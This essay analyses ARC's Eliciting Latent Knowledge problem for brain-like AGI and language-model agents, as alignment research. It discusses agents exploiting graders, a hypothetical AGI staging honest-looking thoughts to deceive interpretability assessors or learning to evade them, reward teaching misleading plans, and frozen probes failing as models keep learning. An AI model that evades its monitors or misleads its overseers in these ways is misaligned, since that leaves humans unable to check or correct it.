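In a series of posts in 2022, Turner argued that capable agents need not search for whatever plan an evaluator rates highest, and that people shouldn't try to build agents that do. He calls this pattern "grader-optimization". One part of the system, the actor, proposes plans, and another, the grader, rates them. An actor that aims only for a high rating has every reason to look for plans that exploit the grader's mistakes. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that could withstand an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident that this would hold even if the grader were somewhat smarter than the actor.

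He illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to take school seriously, and who can make him care either about working hard or about what she would rate as working hard. At first, both versions of the boy behave the same way. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so she overrates any plan that involves being near the teacher. The boy who cares about her ratings works this out and starts spending time near the teacher. As he gets cleverer, he finds bigger errors in her ratings to exploit. The boy who cares about working hard considers a few plans and drops any that he expects would distract him. He can still make mistakes, but he isn't looking for plans that cause them.

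Turner applies the objection to ARC's reporter as well. He wants people to give up on several schemes, including an AI motivated to find plans for which a direct translator reports that the diamond is in the room. Even a direct translator will have flaws, and such an AI would search for them. Another participant in the discussion of ARC's report had in mind a different use, in which the planner proposes an action, people question the reporter about the action's likely consequences, and they use their verdict to train the planner. The planner would then have no built-in aim of getting a "yes", although training could still give it that aim.

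The agent in Byrnes's account is closer to the boy who considers a few plans. Byrnes suggests that its way of deciding evolved from something like the way bacteria swim. A bacterium swims straight for a while, then tumbles in a random direction, and it tumbles more often when its surroundings are getting worse. A brain similarly keeps a thought while it seems good and otherwise tries another, so it may not settle on the best-rated thought available. If 1 plan in 10,000 involves tampering, as in the invented rate used earlier, an agent that compared three independent plans would have about a 0.03% chance of finding a tampering plan, compared with 63% for a planner that examined 10,000.

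Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that considering only two or three plans doesn't make an agent safe, because the plans aren't random and something must have produced them. In one of his examples, the trainers reward an agent for producing pictures of diamonds because they mistake the pictures for real diamonds. The agent comes to value pictures of diamonds and pursues them with all its intelligence, although it has no grader to fool. Turner accepts that an agent's values matter, but thinks that small flaws in them do far less harm than small flaws in a grader when a powerful search optimizes against it.

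Shah's example resembles the SmartVault's failure, except that the selection happens during training rather than when the agent chooses a plan. A brain-like AGI could learn in this way to put pictures in front of camera lenses, since valence trains the Thought Generator as well as evaluating its thoughts. Misleading plans therefore remain a danger, but ARC's picture of a planner that finds one almost every time doesn't apply to brain-like AGI. Language-model agents are in much the same position, since reward can also teach them to produce misleading plans.

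### Concepts that don't come from sentences

*Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC's call for solutions, says that ELK seems particularly hard when the mismatch between the AI's ontology and the human's can be arbitrarily severe. A language model learns mostly from text that people wrote using their own concepts, whereas a brain-like AGI would build its world model mainly by predicting its sensory input. Byrnes imagines this world model as something like ten million unlabelled nodes with a billion connections between them. One connection might represent the fact that a certain brand of tyre often comes with a certain style of hubcap, but record only that node 1984357 implies node 9238572 with a strength of 0.16209.

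*New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* points out that people invented language from scratch, whereas language models need language in their training data. This supports the premise that brain-like learning doesn't depend on sentences. One objection is that human concepts come from the same kind of learning, so an AGI that applied the brain's learning principles to similar experience might arrive at concepts closer to ours than a system trained on text would. The AGI would presumably also read and listen to people and so connect many of its concepts to words, and a reporter could start from those concepts.

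Severe mismatches seem more likely where the AGI has senses that people lack, such as the drone's laser ranging, or understands something that no person does. A language model could also understand something that no person does, so how far an AI's knowledge goes beyond ours may matter more than whether it first learned from text or from a camera.

### Speech as an action

A language model that has only learned to predict text doesn't choose its words for their effects. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a model that completes a sentence about breaking a mirror with a mention of seven years of bad luck. This isn't an error, because the model is predicting how the text ends, and a text about a broken mirror probably does end that way. If the text is a question about whether the superstition is true, the same model may continue it by explaining that it isn't.

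Byrnes calls this kind of imitation "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and thinks nothing in biology works this way. A child who hears a neighbour swear learns to expect swearing from the neighbour, but won't swear without some motive. A language model that has learned to predict swearing at a certain point in a text will produce it there.

A brain-like AGI would decide what to say the same way it decides what to do. The thought "I'll tell them the diamond is safe" would occur to it, the Thought Assessors would score the thought, and the AGI would tell them so if the valence were positive. Its knowledge about the diamond would influence its answer only by affecting the valence. If it wanted to keep the owner calm while a burglar left with the diamond, it would choose its answer to serve that plan.

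Asking the AGI a question would therefore reveal what it wanted people to believe, which might not be what it knew. To find out what it knew, people need a source of information that the AGI doesn't produce on purpose. ARC's reporter is meant to be such a source, as are Byrnes's interpretability assessors, which give the AGI no reward.

If an AGI were motivated to be honest, its owners could just ask it what it knows. But they would first have to establish that its motive was honesty and not a wish to avoid getting caught. They can't find that out by asking, so they would need a reporter, or something like one, to check its motive before they could rely on its answers.

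The contrast with language models is also less sharp than the mirror example suggests. After chatbots learn to predict text, developers train them with rewards that affect what they say. In the arithmetic experiment by Harris and colleagues, for example, rewards usually taught the model to adjust its answers to the description of the judge. The reward came immediately, so the model didn't need to plan ahead. But a language model that works as an agent also writes messages as steps in longer tasks, and if it is rewarded for finishing those tasks, training reinforces whichever messages helped, true or false.

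The argument that treats speech as an action applies to brain-like AGI from the start, because such a system can speak only by choosing to. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes attributes the abilities of language models overwhelmingly to imitation. The more those abilities come from rewards for getting things done, the better the argument applies to language models too.

### An agent that learns it is being read

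Once people act on a reporter's output, the agent has a reason to care about that output. Suppose the owners pause a brain-like AGI whenever an assessor detects thoughts about tampering with cameras. If the AGI dislikes being paused, learning from experience could steer it away from those thoughts, or teach it to think about cameras in terms that the assessor doesn't detect. It could learn this without knowing that the assessor exists.

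If it did know, it could try to produce the readings it wanted. Byrnes notes that someone who tears up at the thought of shivering kittens can use that thought to cry on command. An AGI could similarly call up honest-looking thoughts while its owners were checking for honesty. To do this well, it would need a model of its owners that predicts what they would conclude from each thought.

The result resembles ARC's human simulator, except that the agent simulates a person, whereas ARC worried that the reporter would. Even a perfectly honest reporter would then pass on thoughts that the agent had staged.

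Turner's story of the hard-working boy includes a harmless version of the skill this would take, which is predicting one's future thoughts and acting to change them. When his friends are talking about a video game before school, the boy predicts that he will daydream about it in class if he stays, so he makes an excuse and leaves.

Training gives ARC's predictor much less incentive to behave like this, because it rewards only predicting video. The planner might find plans that fool the reporter, but training would not reward the predictor for disguising its latent state. Language models fall in between. In 2026, explanations of Claude's activations suggested that it sometimes suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. This is some evidence that a language model can represent its examiners, but not that it arranges its activations to mislead them.

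### World models in agents that weren't given one

A brain-like AGI would have a predictive model by design. But a language model trained as an agent may have learned one anyway, in which case the first premise does little to favour brain-like AGI. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They also showed how to extract the model from the agent's policy, without looking inside the agent. They assume that:

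- the environment has a finite number of states and at least two available actions, some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, and the probabilities of what follows each action never change;
- the agent can see the complete state of the environment;
- it takes a goal as input and follows a deterministic policy, where a goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state, or a choice between such sequences; and
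- on every such goal, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

The method offers the agent a series of choices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone wants to know how often a switch closes a door. They tell the agent to press the switch 100 times and pursue one of two goals, that the door closes at most 50 times or that it closes more than 50 times. The agent's first action shows which goal it has chosen, and a competent agent will choose the more likely one. They then repeat the test with numbers other than 50. If the agent's choice changes at around 70, its policy implies that the switch works about 70% of the time. Similar tests for every state and action recover the whole model.

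If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the recovered estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.5, the estimate from a perfect agent that can manage 51 sub-goals is off by at most 0.1. An agent that succeeds only a quarter as often as a perfect one gives the same guarantee if it can manage 201 sub-goals. So even an unreliable agent must have learned a good model if it can achieve long enough sequences of goals. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events, because the possible error is larger relative to P. If P is 0.001, the estimate from the perfect agent with 51 sub-goals could be off by about 0.006, six times the true value.

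Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the probabilities. It might still have a world model, but it doesn't need one.

They also tried the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the last assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

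The most serious limitation for ELK is that the theorem covers only agents that see their whole environment, which rules out cases such as a covered camera lens. Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what an agent with a partial view would have to learn about hidden variables, which are what ARC wants a reporter to describe. They also note that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model for planning, or what it "knows" in any deeper sense.

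The method also doesn't avoid the problem of ontology identification. To find out what an agent expects to happen to a diamond, someone would have to give it goals about the diamond and make sure it didn't take them to be about the diamond's image. Richens and colleagues suggest that extracting world models could help people supervise agents that know more than they do. But their method extracts a predictor, and in ARC's problem, people already have one.

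Language-model agents don't meet the theorem's assumptions exactly, because they see only part of the computers and people they deal with and will fail at some goals altogether. But the theorem doesn't depend on how an agent works or how it was trained, so it gives some reason to expect that a language model that succeeds at long and varied tasks has learned to predict what its actions will lead to. Richens and colleagues also cite experiments that found signs of implicit world models, and even of planning, in agents whose designers built in neither.

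The 2026 research on reading activations indirectly supports the claim that language models carrying out long tasks have predictive models. Claude, for example, seems to have represented a user's supposed native language without mentioning it. But that is a belief about the present situation, not a prediction of what an action would do. None of the activation-reading experiments described earlier recovered a predictive model from a language model in the middle of a long task, so the claim remains an inference from the theorem.

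### Would a brain-like world model be easier to read?

In a debate with Byrnes, a commenter argued that brain-like AGI would be the more natural fit. They expected its world model to be more compact than today's leading language models, closer to the human mind, and separate from the policy, whereas an ordinary network may store the world model and policy in the same neurons. People could then run a suspect policy inside the world model and discard the policy if it was predicted to kill far more people than ordinary human behaviour does.

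Byrnes replied that "easier" means little without a workable plan, just as a 100 km asteroid would be easier to survive than a 150 km one, but either would kill everyone. He asked how anyone could tell whether a plan would kill 200 million people if it were a list of a few thousand unlabelled nodes. He also pointed out that a person at work consults and changes their world model perhaps five times a second, and that an AGI running at human speed would presumably do the same.

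*New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* calls the comparison with language models a "red herring", because millions of entries would still be hard to understand whichever system was easier to read. The model would also keep changing, and a company that repeatedly paused its AGI to inspect it would lose out to a competitor that didn't.

The commenter's proposal can't work without a solution to ELK. If the world model predicts video, the video may show a picture of a diamond rather than a real one, and if it predicts a latent state, someone has to translate that state into terms people can understand. Byrnes's question about the 200 million people is a larger-scale version of ARC's question.

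But his objections about scale and speed apply mainly to people who inspect the model by hand. If the AGI had five thoughts a second and an inspector spent one minute on each, checking a minute of the AGI's thinking would take five hours. A trained reporter could remove much of this delay by reading every thought as it occurred, but people would still have to find out whether the reporter was translating correctly and would keep doing so.

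The comparison also matters more for ELK than Byrnes's label suggests, because a world model whose concepts are closer to human ones can have a simpler direct translator. Training is then more likely to find that translator instead of the human simulator. But nobody can measure how close a brain-like world model's concepts are to human ones until someone builds such a model.

### A judgement for each component

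Brain-like AGI is the better example of why people would want a reporter, mainly because its own answers are actions that serve its goals. But it is a less natural fit for ARC's reporter, which relies on a predictor that people can consult about any plan and that gains nothing from how the reporter reads it. The table compares brain-like AGI with language-model agents by how closely their components match ARC's setting.

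| Component | Fit of brain-like AGI | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Closer | It learns by predicting sensory input, which could include camera footage |
| Latent state | Worse | People can't insert a thought of their choice, and a thought may omit facts that the AGI knows |
| Planner | About equal | Neither system has to search for the top-rated plan, but reward can teach either one to mislead |
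| Ontology | Slightly closer, with low confidence | It has concepts that didn't come from human text, though they may turn out to resemble ours |
| Answers to questions | Closer | It speaks only when it expects speaking to serve its goals |
| Reporter | Worse | Each assessor answers one fixed question, and the AGI has more opportunity to learn to manage what the assessors read |
| Stability | Worse | Its world model goes on changing after the reporter's training ends |

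## What continued learning does to a trained reporter

A brain-like AGI would keep learning while people used it, so a reporter trained on one version of its world model would soon have to read another. Depending on what the model learns, this can make an honest reporter more accurate or cause it to give answers unrelated to the question.

### Four kinds of change

Suppose the owner of the SmartVault has trained a direct translator and freezes it while the world model keeps learning from new footage.

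The model may form new beliefs without changing what its variables mean. For example, it might learn that a van parked outside is usually followed by a theft within the hour. Only the variables' values and probabilities change, so the translator needs no adjustment, and its answers improve because the information it passes on is better.

Recoding changes how the model stores its concepts but not the concepts themselves. The model still has all the information it had before, but the numbers that used to give the diamond's position now hold something else, so the translator is reading the wrong numbers.

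The model may also acquire new concepts. Suppose it used to recognise diamonds by their shape and sparkle, then learns to tell real ones from glass copies and records the difference in a new variable. The translator still reads the old variables correctly. But if a burglar leaves a glass copy on the pedestal, those variables record a sparkling, diamond-shaped object, and the translator reports that the diamond is there. Before the model could tell glass from diamond, this answer would have been wrong only because the model was wrong too. Now the new variable records that the object is glass and the translator doesn't report it, which is a failure to elicit latent knowledge.

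Finally, the model may replace its old concepts. It might stop tracking objects and instead record what is at each point in space. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar case, in which people adopt a better model of the world that a machine has found for them. The new model may lack familiar variables such as "diamond", or it may keep them with different meanings. A change in meaning would be just as bad as losing the variables, and worse if nobody noticed it.

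Real learning would probably mix all four, and some failures would be easier to notice than others. Recoding spoils answers that people can check as well as those they can't, so a few routine checks should reveal it. A new concept may spoil only the answers that depend on it, such as those about glass copies that no person could recognise.

### A rotation that changes no prediction

Recoding can ruin a reporter without changing the world model's predictions. Suppose the latent state consists of two numbers. The first, z₁, is +1 if the diamond is in the room and −1 if it isn't. The second, z₂, is +1 if the hallway light is on and −1 if it is off. The light is equally likely to be on or off, whether or not the diamond is in the room. The reporter answers "yes" if the first number is positive.

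Further learning then rotates the latent state by an angle θ. The first number becomes

z₁·cos θ − z₂·sin θ,

and the second becomes z₁·sin θ + z₂·cos θ. The decoder learns to undo the rotation, so the model predicts exactly the same video as before. The frozen reporter still looks at the first number, which now takes these values:

| Rotation | Diamond present, light on | Diamond present, light off | Diamond gone, light on | Diamond gone, light off | Correct answers |
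|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 100% |
| 30° | 0.37 | 1.37 | −1.37 | −0.37 | 100% |
| 60° | −0.37 | 1.37 | −1.37 | 0.37 | 50% |
| 90° | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 50% |
| 150° | −1.37 | −0.37 | 0.37 | 1.37 | 0% |

The reporter is always right until the rotation reaches 45°, and just beyond that it is right only half the time. Its answers show no sign of the coming drop, although the number it reads gets closer to zero in some cases.

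At 60° the reporter answers "yes" whenever the hallway light is off, wherever the diamond is. A planner that needed a "yes" could get approval for any plan by including a command that turns off the light. It would no longer have to fool the camera or a person.

Nothing in the world model's training prevents such a rotation. If the prior, posterior and decoder in ARC's variational autoencoder all rotate together, both terms of its loss stay the same. Rotating the state therefore doesn't reduce the loss, but gradient descent can still rotate it as a side effect of learning something else.

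ARC's pseudocode gives the reporter z and not the video, so a human simulator that bases its answers on the video has to decode z first. If it uses the world model's current decoder, it will keep working, because the rotation doesn't change the decoded video. If it learned its own copy of the decoder, and people then froze that copy, the rotation will garble the video it reconstructs, and it will fail too.

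### Learning that happens inside the model

ARC's formal statement of the problem leaves all this out because it concerns a model whose training has finished. Christiano and colleagues set aside agents whose concepts change, a decision that matters more for a frozen reporter than the mostly framing difference they consider it to be, since the reporter could meet all of ARC's conditions on the day training ended and be giving wrong answers a month later. The owner could train another reporter for each new version of the world model, but a system that learns from every observation never reaches a final version.

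Christiano and colleagues discuss learning that happens inside a trained model's computation. After identifying the objects in a scene, a predictor might train a small specialized model to simulate them faster. That inner model could have its own latent knowledge, and its concepts could differ from one scene to the next, so no fixed translation would work for every scene. The reporter would have to solve a small version of ELK each time by training an inner reporter and passing on its answers.

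The same problem can recur one level down, because training may produce a reporter that trains its inner reporters to answer as a person would. Christiano and colleagues call this a "meta-human-simulator". They sketch some remedies but put the problem off until they understand the simpler case better. They were unsure whether ontology identification, the part they chose to work on, made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

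A brain-like AGI would fit this description if we think of its learning algorithm as a fixed program and its world model as data the program produces while it runs. The AGI's concepts would then be part of that data, and a reporter with a fixed dictionary could not translate new concepts as they formed.

### A penalty for working with too many predictors

One of the penalties that ARC considered would reward a reporter for being easy to break in this way. A direct translator relies on details of one particular predictor. To find out whether a diamond is in the room, it might test whether the 38th variable equals the 187th, and this test would be meaningless in a predictor that uses those variables for something else. A human simulator needs only the video, so it could work with many different predictors. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest adding a term like

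log(number of predictors that the reporter works well with)

to the reporter's loss. A reporter "works well" with a predictor if its answers look plausible to a person who sees what that predictor expects to happen.

Nobody can count all these predictors, so the proposal estimates how easy it is to find a simpler one. For a predictor with parameters θ, let

L(θ) = C(θ) + ‖θ‖²,

where C(θ) measures how implausible the reporter's answers are when it reads that predictor. The second term is the sum of the squared parameters, a rough measure of complexity. Starting from the real predictor θ_P, gradient descent searches for an alternative θ_A with a lower L. The penalty is then

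L(θ_P) − L(θ_A) + ‖θ_R‖²,

where θ_R are the reporter's own parameters.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that L(θ_P) is 100 for both reporters. A very simple alternative predictor is enough for the human simulator, so its L(θ_A) is 10. The direct translator gives implausible answers with most alternatives, and the best one has an L of 80. If the simulator's own complexity is 5 and the translator's is 30, their penalties are 95 and 50. The translator has the lower penalty even though it is more complex. The reasoning is that a description of how to translate a predictor also describes much of the predictor.

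A bad reporter can get the same advantage by memorising the predictor. Before answering each question, it checks a randomly chosen detail of the predictor against its memorised copy. It gives a nonsensical answer if the two differ, and otherwise simulates a person. This reporter works with exactly one predictor, which is the best possible result under the penalty, and the checks take very little computation.

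It does have to store the description, but this takes little space if the predictor is simple to describe. For example, a predictor that models low-level physics may apply a few laws to an enormous number of atoms. The predictor would also need information about how those atoms are likely to be arranged, including everything it has learned about people, which would make the description longer. Christiano and colleagues doubt that the extra length is enough to make the penalty work, but they don't consider the question settled.

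The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of entries to an early 2022 contest, describes an extension of the idea that would also penalise a reporter if a small modification could make it work with many predictors. A scrambled version of the memorising reporter avoids this penalty, because modifying the scrambled program would be as hard as learning a human simulator from scratch.

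If the world model keeps learning, a reporter that works with few predictors is also likely to go out of date. Each update turns the world model into a different predictor, and the penalty favours reporters that don't work with both the old and new versions. The memorising reporter might fail first, because it would give nonsensical answers even to easy questions as soon as an update changed a detail it checks. Continued learning would therefore expose this cheat, unless people responded to these answers by retraining the reporter and it memorised the new model.

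### Drift in animal brains

How neurons represent things can change even when an animal has nothing new to learn, which neuroscientists call representational drift. In the best-known study, Driscoll and colleagues (2017) recorded neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of mice that had already learned to run a T-shaped maze almost perfectly. According to the summary in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, individual neurons came to prefer different places in the maze over time, and decoders trained on one day's recordings did progressively worse on more distant days. The decoders resembled frozen reporters because they became worse at reading the neurons even though the mice still knew their way around the maze.

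Schoonover and colleagues (2021) found more drastic drift in the piriform cortex, which processes smells. A linear classifier trained to distinguish odours on the first day performed close to chance about a month later. The piriform cortex may be an extreme case. As *Wider Than the Sky* explains, it lacks the orderly maps that brains use for sights and sounds. According to *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex*, daily exposure to an odour halves the drift in the piriform cortex's response to it.

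Other areas change much less. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* found that responses to odours were fairly stable over several months in neurons of the olfactory bulb, which sends smell information to the piriform cortex. The evidence from people is weaker. *Tastes and retronasal odours evoke a shared flavour-specific neural code* used brain scans of the human insula and found that decoders for taste did worse when trained and tested on different days (p = 0.044), but decoders for odour showed no significant difference.

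Some of this drift resembles the rotation in the diamond example. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* notes that earlier studies found changes within single regions to be consistent with orthogonal transformations, which are rotations and reflections that preserve the distances between patterns of activity while changing what each neuron does. A frozen decoder could still work after such a change if the change only affected directions the decoder ignores, which neuroscientists call the "null coding space". *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* tested this on recordings from the posterior parietal cortex of mice. The drift was more constrained than chance would predict, but part of it still made a frozen decoder less accurate.

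Not all the measured drift reflects a change in how neurons encode things. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* found similar changes in a part of the hippocampus that had no reliable representation of the images the mice were seeing, and it attributes part of the drift to changes in behaviour and arousal, such as how much the mice ran. *Changes in perceptual sampling* argues that animals also take in the same scene differently from one time to the next. A reporter on a brain-like AGI could start to fail because the AGI's attention had shifted, even if its world model had hardly changed.

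Brain–computer interfaces show how drift affects a decoder that someone depends on. They record neurons through implanted electrodes and convert the activity into, for example, cursor movements. Their accuracy often falls over days, and engineers commonly have to recalibrate them. Changes in the brain aren't the only cause, because the electrodes can also shift, and individual neurons drop out of the recording or appear in it. The user can see when the cursor goes the wrong way and try to compensate. When only the AI can answer a question, nobody gets such immediate feedback about a wrong answer.

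### Probes on networks that kept training

Developers often train language models further, so researchers can fit a probe to one version and test it unchanged on the next. Duan (2026) did this with two models of about 2 and 7 billion parameters in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests a model should refuse. Duan then updated the models in twelve ways, which gave 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update, layer and random seed.

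Compressing the models by storing their weights less precisely reduced a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in just 1–3% of cases. Even light fine-tuning did so in 43–54% of cases. In about 14% of cases the AUROC ended up below 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable.

The models had mostly kept the information. When Duan retrained probes on the updated models in 42 cases, the probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, as one would expect from recoding.

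Fine-tuning and compression together caused a large drop in 57% of cases for probes of personal information, but in only 8% for probes of requests that ought to be refused. Duan suggests that the personal-information probes got worse partly because some of the fine-tuning taught the models to handle such information differently. If so, a SmartVault that keeps learning about burglars might change how it represents the variables its owner asks about. However, some of the fine-tuning also changed how the models refuse requests, and the refusal probes rarely declined much.

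*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found much smaller losses after heavier training. The study took probes that detect unsafe requests in four base models and applied them to two successors of each model. One successor had trained on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger reasoning model, and the other was the developer's chat version. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The choice of task probably explains part of the difference from Duan's results, because Tsatsos's main test used the same prompts as Duan's refusal probes, which were the most stable of Duan's four kinds.

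Tsatsos also calculates how much a rotation should weaken a frozen probe if the safe and unsafe prompts form two equal, round clouds of points. After a rotation of θ, the probe keeps cos θ of the separation between the clouds, or 87% at 30°. If a probe trained on the new model would have an AUROC of 0.90, the frozen one would have about 0.87 at 30° and 0.74 at 60°. The decline is gradual, unlike the collapse at 45° in the diamond example, because the data vary smoothly. In the models trained on reasoning examples, the probes kept 88–98% of the separation, more than the 82–86% expected from the angles. Perhaps some of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probes' output.

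A probe's answers can change while its AUROC stays stable, because AUROC measures how the probe ranks prompts, not which side of the threshold between "yes" and "no" they fall on. On a second set of prompts, which sounded alarming but were harmless, the same probes wrongly flagged 29–42% when applied to the base models and 38–68% when applied to the successors trained on reasoning examples. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect how harmful a request appears, which is a mild version of the human simulator's fault.

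Reinforcement learning is closer to what a brain-like AGI would do in use, and here the results are mixed. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that the score of a frozen probe fell steadily from 0.864 to 0.714 as a model trained for a reward on coding tasks. Probes refitted at each checkpoint also got worse, ending at 0.792, so refitting recovered about half the loss. Tsatsos found that some other models hardly changed during reinforcement learning, and left them out of the main study because they couldn't be used to test whether a probe survives change.

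The model may have lost the half that refitting didn't recover, or stored it in a form the probe couldn't read. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, give an example of the second. They simulated a pole attached to a moving cart and passed its true state through a reversible nonlinear function. Linear probes then did poorly, while nonlinear ones recovered the state perfectly. A reporter may therefore need to become more complex after the world model recodes its information, even if none has been lost.

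Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also tested three kinds of trained world model, including one from the Dreamer family, on simple control tasks. Some agents earned high rewards even though their predicted latent states went wrong within a few steps. An agent's good performance therefore doesn't show that its world model is still a sound source for the reporter. These experiments come closest to ARC's setting, but they didn't test a frozen probe on agents that kept learning.

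How long a reporter keeps working may depend on where it attaches. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared language models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models' representation of a text's authorship changed little at the positions of the text itself. Post-training reorganised this information at the position where the model forms its answer, and in four of six model families it became harder to read there on at least one set of texts. This suggests that a reporter should read the world model's representation of events rather than a later stage where the agent decides what to do about them.

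How closely a reporter depends on the model's weights may also matter. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) followed models through pretraining, which changes them far more than fine-tuning does. One probe, trained after 400,000 steps of pretraining, still had an AUROC of 0.74 after 2,627,000 steps. Another design worked by adjusting particular weight matrices and became obsolete as those matrices changed. But these probes predicted benchmark performance, and a signal of general competence may be easier to track than the location of a diamond.

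None of these probes was tested on cases where the truth differs from what a person would believe and nobody could tell the two apart. The experiments are good evidence that a frozen reader can stop working while the information is still there, but they give little evidence about whether an honest reporter would stay honest if people kept retraining it.

### Would repeated updates favour the human simulator?

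When a frozen reporter begins to fail, its owner will want to train it again. The rotation example suggests how retraining could gradually turn a direct translator into a human simulator, although no experiment has tested this. Each time the world model drifts, the translator starts making mistakes on questions that people can check, while a human simulator that uses the current decoder does not. Training moves the reporter towards whatever answers those questions correctly, so over many rounds it might rely increasingly on simulation.

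A reporter could contain both a translator and a simulator, each with a share of influence. In an example with invented numbers, the translator starts with nine times as much influence as the simulator. After each update to the world model, the translator gets 80% of the easy questions right and the simulator gets all of them. If training multiplies each method's influence by its accuracy, the two will be about equal after ten updates, and the simulator will have about ten times as much influence after twenty. Gradient descent doesn't follow this rule, and it would repair the translator between updates, so the example shows only which method the updates favor.

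*ELK prize results* contains the closest published argument, which at first supports the opposite conclusion, that an honest reporter would stay honest as its predictor improves. Several contestants proposed training a reporter for each of a series of gradually stronger predictors. For the weakest predictor, direct translation might be the easiest way to answer questions. Each later predictor would differ only slightly from the one before, so a small correction would keep the translator working, while switching to a human simulator would mean adding a whole model of human reasoning. The Alignment Research Center compares this to a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest, because preserving honesty takes only small updates.

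In the diamond example, an owner who corrected the reporter after every few degrees of rotation would never see it make a mistake, and the human simulator would never gain an advantage. This only works if the loss responds to the shrinking numbers. If the loss only counts wrong answers, the reporter will get no correction before 45°, when half its answers will become wrong at once.

The counterexample in *ELK prize results* is a predictor that develops a second, fundamentally different way of predicting. For example, a predictor that used to simulate every cell in the Game of Life might also start tracking moving objects. At first it gives the new method very little weight, so its predictions change smoothly. The direct translator can't change smoothly, because it needs a new dictionary for the new method. If that dictionary is more complex than a human simulator, adding the simulator will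 be easier. The reporter would then translate some facts honestly and simulate a person for others, depending on how the predictor represented them.

This danger arises when the world model gains new concepts or replaces old ones. Recoding alone doesn't create it, because the old dictionary needs only a correction. A mixed reporter would also be hard to catch. It would keep answering honestly about things the world model learned long ago, but it would simulate human answers about whatever the model learned most recently, which people are least likely to understand.

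Several considerations weaken the case that repeated updates favour the human simulator:

- The simulator can go out of date too. It may have its own copy of the decoder, or borrow the world model's representation of how people reason, and either could stop matching the current model.
- People also learn. If the owner discovers that last month's diamond was glass, the people who label the answers will start to look for glass copies. A simulator of their old judgement will then get those questions wrong, while a translator that can read the model's concept of glass copies will get them right.
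- The pressure builds up only if each round of training starts from the previous reporter. If the owner trains a new one from scratch each time, the outcome depends on which kind of reporter training tends to find, as it did the first time.

Duan's retrained probes recovered nearly all their lost performance, which shows that a new readout can be easy to find after modest fine-tuning. This somewhat supports the view that small corrections are enough. But the probes were linear classifiers, too simple to contain a model of human reasoning, so they couldn't have turned into human simulators.

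The pressure towards simulation is therefore probably weak when the world model changes gradually and people update the reporter often. It is more worrying when the model learns in jumps, as a person does when a new idea changes how they see a whole subject. Researchers could test this without a brain-like AGI. They could build a small world model of a simulated vault, where they know every hidden fact, and let it keep learning while they retrain a reporter at intervals on easy questions only. If repeated updates favour the human simulator, the reporter's answers about hidden thefts should get worse with each round while its answers to the easy questions stay correct.

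## Proposed training strategies, tested on a fixed and then a changing world model

ARC treats its search for counterexamples as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train an honest reporter, and the breaker looks for a possible world in which it fails. The builder must then show that this world is impossible or propose another strategy. Christiano and colleagues work through several rounds on paper, and in each one the breaker finds a counterexample that the builder can't rule out.

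In a brain-like AGI, the strategy also has to keep working as the world model learns. ARC rarely tested for this, so the answers have to come mostly from extending its arguments.

### Labels from someone who knows the trick

In ARC's starting proposal, the labels come from people who see only the footage and the commands. Better labels could come from a trusted person who operates the vault and tries to fool the people watching. The operator knows what really happened and supplies the answers. A reporter that simulated an observer would give the wrong answer whenever a trick succeeded.

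Christiano and colleagues imagine that the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities. The operator thinks of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around 9. An equally clever observer happens to think of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that the camera is fine.

The observer would have understood number 9 if someone had pointed it out, though, because the trick uses nothing outside human knowledge. So a bad reporter can simulate a more thorough observer who checks all hundred. That reporter goes wrong only when the predictor itself has missed the trick, and the direct translator goes wrong in those cases too, so the two reporters tie again.

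They no longer match once the AI exploits something no person understands, such as an obscure property of transistors that lets innocent-looking commands corrupt the camera's memory. A human operator could find those commands only by accident, and would be as surprised by the result as the observer. Simulating the operator therefore doesn't reveal the tampering either.

Continued learning makes this worse. The model's knowledge grows while the operators' tricks stay within human knowledge, so more and more of the plans available to the planner rely on facts that no label covers. The owner can still reuse the existing labels after the model changes how it represents concepts, because the labels describe footage and commands rather than the latent state.

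### Teaching people what the model knows

If the problem is that people don't understand enough, AI assistants could teach them more. ARC calls anything that improves human understanding "doing science", from reading a book to running an experiment. Researchers have proposed several ways to train assistants for this, including debate and iterated amplification, which break hard tasks into pieces small enough for people to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work. An operator could then use newly discovered physics to set traps that would fool anyone who hadn't learned it.

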